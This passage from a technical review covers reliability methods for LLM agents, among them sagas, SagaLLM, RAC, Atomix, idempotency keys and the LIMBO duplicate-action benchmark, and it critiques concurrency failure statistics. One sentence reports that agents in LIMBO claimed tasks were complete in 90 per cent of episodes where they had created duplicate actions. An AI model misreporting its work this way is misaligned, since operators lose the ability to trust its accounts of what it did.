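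A run with compensating operations is sound if its final state is one that the dependent transactions could have produced on their own. Soundness is guaranteed if the compensating operations commute with all the dependent operations, meaning that their order makes no difference. For example, if A adds 10 to a counter and B adds 5, subtracting 10 leaves only B's addition. But if B read the counter and made a decision based on it, the subtraction does not undo that decision.

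Many acceptable compensations are not sound. In an example from Korth and colleagues, a flight has 100 seats, 95 of them reserved. One customer takes the last five, the airline rejects a second customer who wants three, and the first customer then cancels. The flight ends with 95 reservations, but it would have had 98 if the first customer had never booked. Most airlines would accept this outcome. In the hotel case, someone has to decide whether the company should keep the transfer, resell it or absorb the loss. The system also has to discover that B relied on the hotel, because A's list of steps does not record this.

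Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* recommends several ways to reduce these problems, including a semantic lock, which marks an update as still in progress. If A marks the hotel as "pending", B can wait or choose a refundable transfer, but the marker helps only if B reads it and acts on it.

The order of the steps also matters. Microsoft describes a pivot, the step after which the saga can no longer go back and must finish. If the flight is the hardest part to book, A can make it the pivot and book the hotel afterwards. A must not send the email before the pivot. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, lists this mistake among the common failures of sagas. Another common failure is a charge that arrives after its refund because a step that seemed to have timed out finished late.

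Compensations can also fail, and a person may then have to intervene. Oxide, a computer company, has used sagas heavily to start virtual machines and create disks. It reports that they have been "pretty painful in practice" and have often made its system less reliable.

### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. In its travel-planning design, a model drafts an itinerary, the user approves it, and SagaLLM turns the itinerary into a series of bookings with matching cancellations. SagaLLM adds two main features to the basic saga.

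The first is a dependency graph, which records which operations depend on others and under what conditions. If a flight fails, SagaLLM uses the graph to find the hotel and train bookings that depend on it, then cancels those and replans only that part of the trip. To support this, it stores each operation's inputs, outputs and reasoning outside the agents' contexts so that they aren't lost.

The second feature is independent validation. Separate agents with short contexts check the main agents' output, for example to confirm that the total cost is within budget or that hotel bookings cover every night. If a serious check fails, SagaLLM compensates for the steps that already finished.

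Chang and Geng tested planning but not booking, using four scheduling problems, two of which include a disruption partway through. In one, a family is preparing Thanksgiving dinner when a relative's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended and served dinner half an hour late, although the instructions ruled out both. In the other, a traffic accident disrupts the journey to a wedding. DeepSeek R1's new plan sent a driver to the airport at 1:00, even though the driver had arrived by 12:40.

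Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM avoided such errors by keeping a record of constraints and completed actions. The examples show why this record is useful, but the paper gives no success rates over repeated runs. "Compensation" in these problems meant changing a schedule, so the experiments don't show whether SagaLLM can reliably reverse real bookings.

SagaLLM also lacks a mechanism for serializability among agents. Chang and Geng list as a requirement that concurrent workflows end in the same state as some serial order, but they write in the abstract that SagaLLM relaxes isolation. They describe no locks, version checks or other method to enforce a serial order. The dependency graph covers operations within one planned workflow, so if agent B belonged to another workflow, A's graph would not include the airport transfer.

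### Taking recovery out of the prompt

SagaLLM relies on a model to write the workflow's code, match each action with its compensation and replan after a failure. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model may get any of these tasks wrong, especially when its context is already full of errors and retries. It also argues that developers can't write recovery code in advance for an agent that chooses its steps as it goes.

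RAC therefore puts recovery in software that surrounds the agent. It records every tool call in a log, and when a call fails it takes up to three steps:

1. If the fault seems temporary, RAC tries the call again.
2. If that doesn't work, RAC asks a model for an alternative tool and tries it.
3. If that also fails, RAC compensates for all the completed calls, starting with the latest.

RAC then adds a summary of the events to the agent's context, so the agent can continue without working out the recovery itself. To find the right compensation, RAC can use pairs supplied by the developer, such as `book_flight` and `cancel_flight`. It can also read the pairs from the tools' descriptions or ask a model to identify them, the method used in most of the experiments. Recovery is therefore only partly independent of the model's judgment.

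Perera and colleagues added three problems whose failures the prompt did not mention. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Problem | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| machines break down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| machines break down permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| the third of three flight bookings always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

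The last problem is the most direct test of compensation, because the agent must cancel the first two flights. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every approach, including RAC, failed all three runs. Perera and colleagues did not test this problem with handwritten compensation pairs, so it is unclear whether the model chose the wrong pairs.

The comparison with SagaLLM also needs caution because SagaLLM's published code did not run, and Perera and colleagues had to repair it. In one test without limits, their repaired version ran ten rounds of replanning and made 34,000 unnecessary compensations.

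RAC and SagaLLM had similar success rates of 97 to 100 per cent on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks that also counts declining a task without leaving side effects as a success. In the telecom tasks, RAC completed 99 per cent and SagaLLM only 2 per cent. Perera and colleagues think RAC's recovery prompts caused this difference, so it is not good evidence for taking recovery out of the prompt.

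If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it also treats the tool as having no side effects. This is reasonable for a tool that prints text but wrong for one that sends email. And because RAC acts only after a failure, it can't stop an email from being sent too early or prevent another agent from relying on a booking that RAC later cancels.

### Delaying effects with Atomix

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with delay. Its system wraps each tool in an adapter, a small piece of code that identifies what a call reads and changes and whether it can be undone. The system then handles each effect according to its class.

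| Class of effect | Example | When the agent calls the tool | If the transaction commits | If it aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | hotel reservation | the tool runs | the effect stands | Atomix compensates for it |
| Bufferable | change to a local file | Atomix stores the change | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | email or bank transfer | Atomix holds the call | Atomix releases it | Atomix discards it |

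Some reversible effects have a price, such as a hotel's cancellation fee, which remains even after a successful compensation.

A transaction in Atomix usually covers one phase of an agent's work, such as reading, planning and then acting. While the transaction is open, Atomix records every resource it reads or changes. Once all the transaction's tool calls have finished, the orchestration software seals it. Atomix aborts a sealed transaction on any attempt to add another read or effect. Without sealing, Atomix could approve a transaction before recording everything it depended on.

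Sealing alone doesn't make it safe to release the email, because an earlier transaction may still change something that this one has read. Atomix therefore numbers reads and effects in order. Let *e*(*T*) be the highest number in transaction *T*. Each resource *r* has a marker called its frontier. When frontier(*r*) reaches a given number, every transaction with a lower number that touches *r* has either committed or aborted. *T* may commit only if

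frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or changed.

Suppose A's booking is transaction 7 and has read the traveller's passport record, which transaction 5 is still updating. The record's frontier is at 5, so A must wait. When transaction 5 finishes, the frontier can move to 7. Atomix then checks whether the record has changed since A read it. If it has, A aborts and retries. Otherwise, A can commit. Transaction 6 concerns another traveller, so it never delays A.

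MTPO makes an irreversible action wait for every lower-ranked agent, whereas Atomix makes it wait only for earlier work on the same resources. But the orchestration software must detect when no more earlier work on a resource will arrive. As with dependency graphs, this is hard when agents discover what they need as they work. Moving a frontier too late only causes delay, but moving it too early is unsafe, as transactions committed out of order in all 200 trials in which Mohammadi and colleagues did so deliberately.

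### The booking with the email held back

Suppose A uses Atomix and this time prepares the email before it books the flight. The hotel reservation is reversible, so it goes through immediately and A receives a real confirmation. When A calls the email tool, Atomix holds the message and returns a queued status. The flight booking then fails. Atomix aborts the transaction, cancels the hotel and discards the email, so the traveller never receives an itinerary for a cancelled trip.

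If the flight booking succeeds, the orchestration software seals the transaction. Atomix waits for any earlier work on the same resources and then sends the email. The delay works well here because A needs only an acknowledgement from the email tool. If a later step needed the reply to an irreversible call, A could not continue within the same transaction.

Agent B may still see the hotel booking before A commits, because the booking is already in the hotel's system. If B works outside Atomix, it can buy the transfer as before. If B uses Atomix and an adapter classifies the transfer as irreversible, Atomix holds the purchase until A has finished. B should then discover that the hotel booking no longer exists. Mohammadi and colleagues state that Atomix prevents dirty reads, in which one transaction relies on another's uncommitted work. But in their published algorithm, a resource's version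 number rises only when a transaction commits, so it is unclear how B's check would detect that A had aborted and cancelled the booking.

Atomix also can't guarantee that several irreversible effects will either all happen or all not happen. If a transaction releases a bank transfer and then fails to send an email, nothing can recall the transfer. Atomix retries the email a limited number of times, then stops and reports which effects went through.

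### The fault and email tests

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery with GPT-4.1 on retail tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They made tool calls fail at random and counted a run as successful only if the agent completed the task without leaving duplicates or unresolved effects. In a separate test, agents prepared emails for transactions that then failed for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or a stale read. The table compares Atomix with simplified versions of other methods.

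| Method | Clean success with 30% of calls failing | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| checkpoint replay | 53% | 200 |
| saga-style compensation | 7% | 400 |
| try, then confirm or cancel | 3% | 0 |
| locks with a log and rollback | 3% | 0 |
| no protection | 0% | 500 |

Checkpoint replay restores the agent's saved state and repeats the later calls. In the 30 per cent fault test, it succeeded in 16 of 30 tasks and Atomix in 17, a statistical tie. All the other methods in that test, including two that the table omits, scored between 0 and 7 per cent. Checkpoint replay and Atomix also tied in a longer test with 10 per cent of calls failing, at 61 and 67 successes in 114 runs.

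A 30 per cent failure rate is a stress test, not an estimate of normal conditions, and Atomix's advantage over no protection depends on how the faults occur. When about 12 per cent of calls failed in bursts, 67 per cent of tasks succeeded with Atomix and 60 per cent without protection.

Atomix and checkpoint replay differ more clearly in the email test. Replay can restore the agent's memory but can't unsend an email, and repeating the call may send it again. Compensation can't unsend an email either. Two other methods matched Atomix's perfect score, but only after Mohammadi and colleagues wrote special code to make them hold emails. Every method delivered all 500 valid emails, so Atomix did not get its score by blocking everything.

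Unlike a basic saga, Atomix also kept agents from interfering with one another. In each of 100 runs, four agents tried to cancel the same retail order or change its address. They made about five conflicting changes per run without protection and none with Atomix.

### When a tool has the wrong label

These results depend on the adapters describing each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave the email tool the wrong class, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out, because Atomix no longer held them.

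Further tests covered other labelling mistakes, in sets of 200 trials. Listing too many resources caused no errors, since it only made transactions wait unnecessarily. Listing too few led to 66 conflicting changes, because Atomix did not detect that two transactions used the same resource. Leaving out a compensation left 35 effects that Atomix could not undo. Atomix raised an alert in those cases, whereas RAC would have treated the tool as harmless.

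Correct labels also don't ensure that an action's content is correct. Atomix allowed all 22 attempts to commit something invalid until Mohammadi and colleagues added a separate validation check, which blocked them all. SagaLLM's validation agents could fill this role, though their judgments would again depend on a model.

Labels, like declared read and write sets, are much harder to write for a general command line than for narrow tools such as `book_hotel`. Holding every command until the transaction commits would be safe, but the agent would receive only acknowledgements, so it could not use any command's output to choose its next step.

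## Retries and duplicate actions

RAC and Atomix both retry failed tool calls, as most networked software does. A retry is harmless if the first attempt had no effect. But if the first attempt charged a customer and only the reply was lost, a retry charges the customer twice. Duplicates can be prevented in three places: the model, which decides whether to retry; the software that runs the agent and sends its requests; and the tool's interface, which can let a service detect a repeated request.

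### What a timeout leaves open

Suppose an agent asks a billing service to charge a customer $50, and the agent's software stops waiting after 30 seconds without a reply. This timeout has three possible explanations:

1. The service never executed the request.
2. The service executed it, but the reply went missing.
3. The request is still in a queue or in progress and will take effect later.

The agent receives the same error in all three cases. Looking up the customer's charges identifies the second case, where the charge already appears, but can't distinguish the first from the third, because neither shows a charge yet. If the agent retries while the original request is still in progress, both requests can succeed. As with other stale checks, the lookup was accurate when the agent made it but can be out of date by the time the retry is processed.

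*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives a strict rule for when a retry is justified. The agent must have proof that the original attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later, or the service must guarantee that the repeat won't create a second effect. A lookup that finds no record of the original attempt meets neither condition, so under this rule an agent that retries on that basis alone has made a mistake even if no duplicate results.

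### The LIMBO benchmark

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports the largest test of which part of a system can prevent duplicates. Li built LIMBO, a simulated workplace with six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In a typical task, the agent announces a software release on two platforms, opens a ticket and emails a summary. Billing and one social platform accept idempotency keys, but the other services mostly don't. Some lookups lag by two or three minutes, and one platform has no lookup.

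LIMBO can attach any of twelve faults to a chosen write. Some leave the outcome unclear, such as a lost reply, a request that takes effect late, or a batch that stops halfway. Others are plain errors, such as a rate limit. Li tested nine models in a simple agent loop and ran some of them in three production agent programs (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI), for 25,930 episodes in total.

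A program graded each episode against a ledger of every effect that occurred. A duplicate counted even if the agent later undid it, for example by refunding a double charge. An episode was an exactly-once success if every required effect occurred the required number of times and the agent damaged no unrelated records.

### Why checking first is not enough

Li proves that if a request can take effect arbitrarily late, no method based only on checking can guarantee exactly one effect. The proof concerns a write that isn't idempotent and accepts no idempotency key. The agent can learn the outcome only through lookups, which show an effect after a lag of λ.

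Suppose the write times out at time *t*₀. The service may never execute it (the absent world), or may execute it at *t*₀ + δ (the late world). Suppose also that the agent's policy always completes the task within time *T* in the absent world.

1. In the absent world, only a second request can complete the task, so the agent sends one by *t*₀ + *T*.
2. In the late world, the original effect is invisible until *t*₀ + δ + λ. If δ > *T* + λ, every lookup before the second request returns the same result in both worlds.
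3. The agent therefore has the same information in both worlds and also sends the second request in the late one.
4. The original request then takes effect too, which creates a duplicate.

With a two-minute lag, for example, an agent that always retries within ten minutes will duplicate any write that takes effect after fifteen. Choosing at random whether to retry doesn't help either, because by the same reasoning, an agent that completes the task 80 per cent of the time when the original write never takes effect will create a duplicate at least 80 per cent of the time when that write takes effect late.

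The proof doesn't apply to an agent that never retries, but that agent leaves some work undone. It also doesn't apply if the service guarantees that a request takes effect within some time Δ or not at all. The agent can then wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ, check again and retry safely if it finds nothing. It could also retry safely if the service confirmed that it had cancelled the original request.

### Why keys are enough

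The client chooses one idempotency key for each intended action and sends it with the first request and every retry. Li's second proof shows that this is sufficient for the service to execute the action exactly once. The first request, its retries and any duplicates the network delivers all have the same key, so the service executes at most one of them. The client retries until it receives an acknowledgement, so the service executes at least one.

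This argument holds only if the service executes each key at most once and returns the original outcome for repeats, and if a batch that stops halfway resumes where it left off. The first request must also include the key, because a key added only to the retry can't identify the original.

The payments company Stripe, for example, limits this protection. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its interface may delete a key after 24 hours, and reusing the key once it is deleted starts a new operation. Stripe also rejects a repeated request if its parameters differ from the original's. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, a retry sent while the original request is still running returns a conflict error. The client should then wait and retry with the same key, because a new key could start a second operation.

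Stripe's version 1 also departs from Li's conditions. It saves the first response, even a server error, and returns it for every repeat of the request. A client could therefore retry indefinitely without receiving an acknowledgement, even though the operation may have taken effect. Stripe tells developers to look up the payment instead. Version 2 tries to complete the failed work when the client retries.

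### What the models did

The table shows how often agents in the simple loop created a duplicate, depending on what had happened to the write.

| What happened to the write | What the agent received | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| it took effect, but the reply went missing | timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| it took effect, but the service reported a failure | server error | 8% | 47% |
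| it took effect 90 seconds after the request | timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| the network delivered it twice | success | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models almost always checked whether an action had succeeded before retrying it. This works when the check can reveal the outcome, but fails when the original request is still in progress. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to post an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It checked the recent posts, found nothing and posted again. The original request then took effect, so the announcement appeared twice. GPT-6 Astra got the same timeout on the same task, but asked a human operator and avoided the duplicate.

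Agents that waited before retrying usually didn't wait long enough. All 123 that paused for at least a minute still created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services with slow lookups, and they waited for the documented lag counting from the error, but the lag starts only when the request takes effect. If an email goes out after 90 seconds and takes another two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, it can't be found there for the first three and a half minutes.

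A lookup can make duplicates more common. Among frontier models, duplicates occurred in 28 per cent of faulty writes with an up-to-date lookup and 31 per cent with a slow one, but 13 per cent with no lookup. Without a way to check, agents asked the operator in 87 per cent of episodes. LIMBO's operator always knows what happened to a failed write, so these results may overstate how well asking for help works in practice.

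Li found that when a lookup could reveal the outcome, the model accounted for 53 per cent of the explained variation in duplicates and the interface for 30 per cent. For late requests and double deliveries, the interface accounted for 81 per cent and the model for 8 per cent. The 8 per cent understates how much the model matters after a timeout, because it also covers double deliveries, which give no sign that anything is wrong and which every model handles equally badly. For late requests alone, the frontier models' duplicate rates ranged from 25 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 72 per cent for Grok 4.7.

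### Offering keys, or waiting

To test the interface directly, Li let every write that wasn't already idempotent accept an idempotency key and changed nothing else. Agents attached keys in 98 per cent of episodes, and the duplicate rate across four models fell from 28 to 4 per cent. It fell from 61 to 9 per cent for late requests and from 74 to 7 per cent for double deliveries.

After late requests, agents reused the original key in 432 retries, and none created a duplicate. All the duplicates came from 58 other retries. In 56 of these, the first attempt had no key, and in the other two the agent had changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end.

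Li compared keys with software that delays the agent's retry, then checks again and blocks the retry if the effect has appeared. Late requests all took effect after 90 seconds in one test, and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in the other. The table gives exactly-once success, with the average simulated episode length in brackets.

| Method | 90-second delay | Varying delay |
|---|---|---|
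| agent decides alone, few keys | 39% (2.9 min) | 34% (2.8 min) |
| wait 2 minutes, then look | 99% (3.8 min) | not tested |
| wait 5 minutes, then look | 99% (6.2 min) | 67% (6.1 min) |
| wait 1 hour, then look | not tested | 84% (49.9 min) |
| agent decides alone, keys on every write | 91% (0.9 min) | 92% (0.9 min) |

When every request arrived quickly, waiting worked better than using keys, because agents sometimes omitted the key from their first attempt. But when delays were unpredictable, even waiting an hour worked less well than using keys. A service that can't offer keys could therefore still help by guaranteeing a short maximum delay.

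### What the agent's software can add

The three production programs had duplicate rates of 27 to 30 per cent, against 26 per cent for the simple loop, and Li concludes that the surrounding software hardly matters. That is true of these three programs, but Li's tests also show that software can make results much worse. Many client libraries automatically repeat a failed request without telling the model. When Li added this behavior, exactly-once success fell from 72 to 50 per cent, because writes whose replies were lost were repeated before the model could check whether they had succeeded.

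Software can also check whether an action went through, so the model doesn't have to. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that runs a read-only check when an error leaves the outcome unclear. If the action is complete, the wrapper reports success. If it isn't, the wrapper repeats the request with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and checks again. Developers have to write a check for each task, and it must cover the whole outcome. For example, an invoice record may exist but lack its amount.

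Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper with Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks, in 300 runs. At the highest fault level, it reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72 to 20 per cent on one task and from 76 to 20 per cent on the other. The unprotected agent was a weak baseline, however, because it was instructed to retry without checking and to omit keys. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried produced duplicates in about 20 per cent of runs, against 28 per cent for the full wrapper, so the checking seems to account for most of the benefit. The remaining duplicates are hard to explain if the wrapper attached keys, unless the simulated tools ignored the keys or repeated actions arrived with new ones.

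Li tried a similar wrapper in LIMBO. It made no difference to exactly-once success with Claude Opus 5.5, which already ran its own checks, and raised it only from 59 to 62 per cent with the weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. A more elaborate version also attached keys wherever a service accepted them and alerted the model when an outcome was unknown. This version raised the weaker model's success to 76 per cent, but made GPT-6 Sol worse at handling late requests. GPT-6 Sol had escalated to the operator in 12 per cent of cases, but did so in only 3 per cent once it was informed that the wrapper would check before any retry. Its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 per cent, because the wrapper's lookup couldn't detect requests in progress either.

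Software can manage keys more reliably than some models. Liu and colleagues gave models a valid key for a timed-out request and, in some prompts, a second key that would not protect against a duplicate action. When the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 trials. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the valid key in only 10, retried with the wrong key in 11, and left the task unresolved in the rest. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the valid key every time. Li suggests that software should assign one fixed key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies on a retry.

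A well-chosen idempotency key can also prevent different agents from duplicating an action. Stripe suggests deriving the key from an object such as a shopping cart, to protect against double submissions. If two agents try to charge for the same cart, Stripe can then recognize the second request as a repeat.

### Durable execution and crashes

The agent's software can also crash partway through a task. Durable execution recovers from this by recording each completed step and replaying the record after a restart. Temporal, a widely used durable execution system, calls a single action, such as charging a card, an activity (*Activity Definition*, Temporal documentation). After a restart, Temporal reruns the workflow's code but returns the saved result of each completed activity instead of repeating it.

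LangGraph works similarly. It restarts an unfinished node from the beginning, but LangChain's *Durable execution* explains that developers can wrap each side effect in a task. LangGraph then retrieves the results of finished tasks instead of repeating them. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* can also run a LangGraph node as a Temporal activity with automatic retries.

An action can be repeated if the software crashes after performing it but before reporting the result. For example, if the software charges a card and then crashes, Temporal has no record of the charge and runs the activity again. Temporal guarantees that it will record the activity's completion exactly once, but the activity itself may run more than once.

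A slow activity can cause the same fault without a crash. Temporal's *Activity Execution* says that Temporal relies on a timeout rather than detecting a lost task directly. A second attempt can therefore start while the first is still running, as a reply in the forum thread *Is it sufficient for the safety of an activity* points out. The recovery system then faces the same ambiguity as an agent after a timeout.

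*Idempotency and retries*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes an alternative mode in AWS's durable-execution software that records the start of a step before running it. If a crash interrupts the step and the developer has also turned off retries, the software reports an error instead of running the step again. This prevents a second charge, but the first may never happen. The table shows the number of charges under each method, depending on when the software crashes.

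| When the software crashes | Run the step again | Never run it again | Run it again with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| after recording the start, before the charge | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| after the charge, before recording the result | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| after recording the result | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last method gives one charge in every row, and it depends on the billing service to enforce the key. The key must also be the same after the crash. Temporal recommends building it from the workflow run and activity identifiers, which stay the same on every attempt. AWS advises developers to generate a random key inside its own recorded step, because a key generated outside the step would change during the replay.

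Because a model's output can vary between runs, a step that both writes and sends an email may send a differently worded message when it runs again. A key computed from the message's content, as in Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper, would also differ, so the mail service would accept both emails. Saving the model's output in one step and sending it in the next avoids this.

### Evidence from real services

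LIMBO's duplicate rates apply only after a fault occurs, so they don't show how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use. Li chose which services in the simulation accept keys, how slow their lookups are and how late requests arrive. The proofs hold wherever their conditions are met, but the simulation can't show how many real services meet those conditions, or whether those services enforce keys correctly when they are overloaded or recovering from a failure.

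The instructions may have made duplicates rarer than they would be in normal use. Each task included an instruction to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed it, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 per cent for faults that a lookup could reveal and from 58 to 71 per cent for late requests.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, leaves idempotency keys to each tool's developer. According to MCP's *Key Changes* (2026), if the connection carrying a response breaks, the client has to send the request again with a new request ID. The server must treat the broken connection as a cancellation, but MCP's *Streamable HTTP* says only that it "SHOULD stop work" as soon as practical. The original request may therefore still take effect, and the new ID doesn't identify the second request as a repeat. The July 2026 changes don't include a standard idempotency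 key. Li recommends adding one, along with a status lookup for every write and published limits on delays.

Logs from real services could settle much of the question if they matched each request to its effects, because they would show how often writes time out and how late the delayed ones take effect. If nearly all delayed writes take effect within seconds, a short wait and a lookup would be enough for most tools, but any service where some take hours needs idempotency keys. A company could also offer keys to a random half of its agents and compare the number of duplicates in each half. It would have to count them in the service's own records, because agents in LIMBO's main experiment reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the episodes in which they had created a duplicate.

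## How common the failures are, and whether better models avoid them

Most experiments so far forced agents to collide, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Yang and colleagues argue that concurrency already explains a large share of the failures recorded in multi-agent systems, and that more capable models won't solve the problem. Their first claim depends on what two earlier studies counted as a failure.

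### The disputed figures

The position paper attributes three published failure rates to concurrency. One is for inter-agent misalignment, a category in MAST, which is a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. Yang and colleagues give its share as 36.9 per cent and trace it to stale reads and inconsistent state. The other two come from Silo-Bench, a benchmark in which agents pool their data to solve a problem. Agents submitted an answer too early in 37.2 per cent of runs, which the position paper attributes to missing barriers, and failed to agree on an answer in 29.9 per cent, which it attributes to conflicting concurrent states.

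Khan holds that MAST documents a different class of failure, namely errors in reasoning and coordination. Khan thinks such taxonomies largely omit concurrency failures because current benchmarks don't make agents compete for shared state.

### What MAST counted

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy built by labelling the faults in recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. One category, inter-agent misalignment, covers six kinds of fault: an agent may restart a conversation and lose its progress, fail to ask for clarification, drift away from the task, withhold information, ignore what another agent told it, or act in a way that contradicts its own reasoning.

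None of these definitions mentions a value that changed after an agent read it. The largest of the six, the mismatch between reasoning and action, accounts for 13.2 per cent and can occur with only one agent. Some of the others could include races. For example, an agent that seems to ignore a message may have started acting before the message arrived. But that case gets the same label as one in which the agent read the message and disregarded it, so the category can't show how many of the failures timing caused.

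The design of the frameworks also limits how many races could have occurred. MetaGPT, for instance, moves work through fixed stages, so one role mostly finishes before the next begins. HyperAgent can run agents in parallel, so stale reads are possible there. The 36.9 per cent figure covers only a subset of 210 runs, and the category's share across all 1,642 runs is 32.3 per cent.

Khan's reading of MAST is therefore the better one. That doesn't mean concurrency failures are rare, because a study will record few of them if its agents rarely run at the same time.

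### What Silo-Bench counted

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a private piece of a data set, such as part of a list of numbers, and asked the group for a result that depends on all of it, such as the largest number. It tested three open-weight models on 30 tasks with groups of 2 to 100 agents. A run succeeded only if every agent submitted the correct answer.

The private data never changed during a run. The agents worked in rounds, and a message sent in one round reached the others at the start of the next. The benchmark therefore already had barriers, and an agent's information could be incomplete but not out of date. In one run, an agent submitted 208 instead of 114 after hearing from only 28 of the 100 agents, although it could have waited another round.

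This is an ordering error in a loose sense, because the agent acted before its inputs had arrived. A rule that rejected any answer until the agent had heard from everyone it needed would have helped, much as LangGraph's join edge delays a step until all its inputs are ready. But the agent controlled when it submitted, whereas nothing controls the timing in a race condition.

The failures to agree fit the concurrency explanation less well. In a run with 100 agents, 86 submitted one answer and the other 14 submitted eleven different answers among them. Each agent submitted its own answer to a question with one fixed solution, so no agent overwrote or invalidated another's work. Lost updates were possible in only one of the three ways the agents could communicate, a shared file store where a later write to a file replaced an earlier one. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored lower with the file store than with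 broadcast messages (31.5 against 40.4 per cent), but GPT-OSS-120B scored slightly higher (16.0 against 14.4 per cent).

The position paper also adds the two rates and reports that barriers and state conflicts account for 67.1 per cent of failures. The sum is wrong because the percentages are shares of all runs (about 301), including the 153 that succeeded, and because it counts the 67 runs with both faults twice. Counting each run once gives 112 + 90 − 67 = 135 runs, or 45 per cent of the total. If only failed runs received these labels, that is 91 per cent of the 148 failures. This share is higher than the published one, but it still measures early submission and disagreement, not races.

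Three people worked on both papers, but the earlier one, by Liu and colleagues, blames the agents' reasoning instead, because agents often gathered the information they needed and then failed to combine it. In 28.6 per cent of runs, an agent had all the data and still made an arithmetic or similar error.

The position paper's remaining figure from Silo-Bench is a loss of up to 100 per cent "at high contention". The loss is the drop in success rate from one agent with all the data to a group of agents. On the hardest tasks, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 26.7 per cent of the time alone and never in a group of 50, a loss of 100 per cent. But the experiment varied the number of agents and the amount of data, not how often agents competed for the same item.

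### Rates that depend on the workload

Khan measured stale generation directly, using GPT-4o agents on three kinds of work. It occurred in 1 per cent of sessions where agents planned and carried out a task, 35 per cent where they triaged requests, and 100 per cent where they edited and reviewed a text. Khan designed the first and last workloads to produce extreme rates and calls the result "a sensitivity check rather than a prevalence finding". An average of the three rates would be meaningless because it would depend on which workloads Khan chose.

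The model's behavior also affects how often failures occur. A causal cascade can happen only if an agent withdraws work that another agent has used. When Khan had three families of models supervise the same triage task, they withdrew plans in 0, 15.5 and 44.5 per cent of sessions. Changing models could therefore make this failure appear or disappear, even if the software handles concurrency in the same way.

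The chance that an action goes wrong because of a race is the product of three quantities:

P(overlap) × P(the change matters, given overlap) × P(nobody corrects it, given that it matters).

The failure rate depends on how often an agent's action overlaps with another agent's change, how often the overlap matters, and how often agents fail to correct the overlaps that matter. Laboratory tests can estimate the last two for a given task. The first depends on how people deploy agents, and most experiments set it by design. Suppose that 30 per cent of overlaps matter and that agents fail to correct 90 per cent of those. If every action overlaps with another agent's change, 27 per cent of actions go wrong. If only 2 per cent of actions overlap, about 0.5 per cent go wrong. The same agents can therefore look dangerous or almost safe, depending on how often their actions overlap.

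### What is known without production traces

Even without data from real deployments, the counter, the canary deployment and the deer-flow bug prove that ordinary software allows these failures, and the theory shows which protections prevent which failures. Public code repositories provide real-world evidence on merge conflicts, but only for agents that work in separate copies of the code.

A count of reported incidents would give only a lower limit on how often agents that share live systems fail. In the canary case, both agents reported success and no alarm went off, so nobody would have filed a report. Searching for errors would also undercount failures, since a lost update usually produces no error.

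A company could measure how often these failures occur by logging the version of every item an agent reads and the version it replaces when it writes. Investigators could then draw the precedence graph for each group of agents and look for cycles. They would not have to judge whether any agent had reasoned well, though someone would still have to decide which cycles did harm. Like S-Bus, this method would miss reads that leave no record.

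A study needs many sessions to detect rare failures. If a failure occurs independently with probability *p* in each session, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5 per cent when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A team that found no failures in 1,000 sessions could therefore conclude only that the rate was probably below 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures per million sessions.

Khan says finding production traces of such failures is an open research question. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, because current benchmarks measure overall success and can't distinguish a concurrency fault from a lack of ability. MAST and Silo-Bench have the same limitation, which weakens Yang and colleagues' own use of them.

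### Dependencies between agents' code

Even if nobody knows how common the failures are, researchers can test whether better models have fewer of them. *AsynCodeBench* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 19 programming tasks from real repositories. Each task is split among specialist agents, and the paper identifies 52 dependencies in which one agent's code is correct only if it fits another's. For example, one agent's code may call a function that another agent has to write.

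Each dependency has its own automatic checks, which the group wrote before testing any model. The Asynchronous Dependency Pass Rate (ADPR) is the share of a task's dependencies that work in the final combined program. If *D* is the set of dependencies and *I*_d is 1 when dependency *d* passes all its checks after integration and 0 otherwise, then

ADPR = (1/|*D*|) Σ *I*_d.

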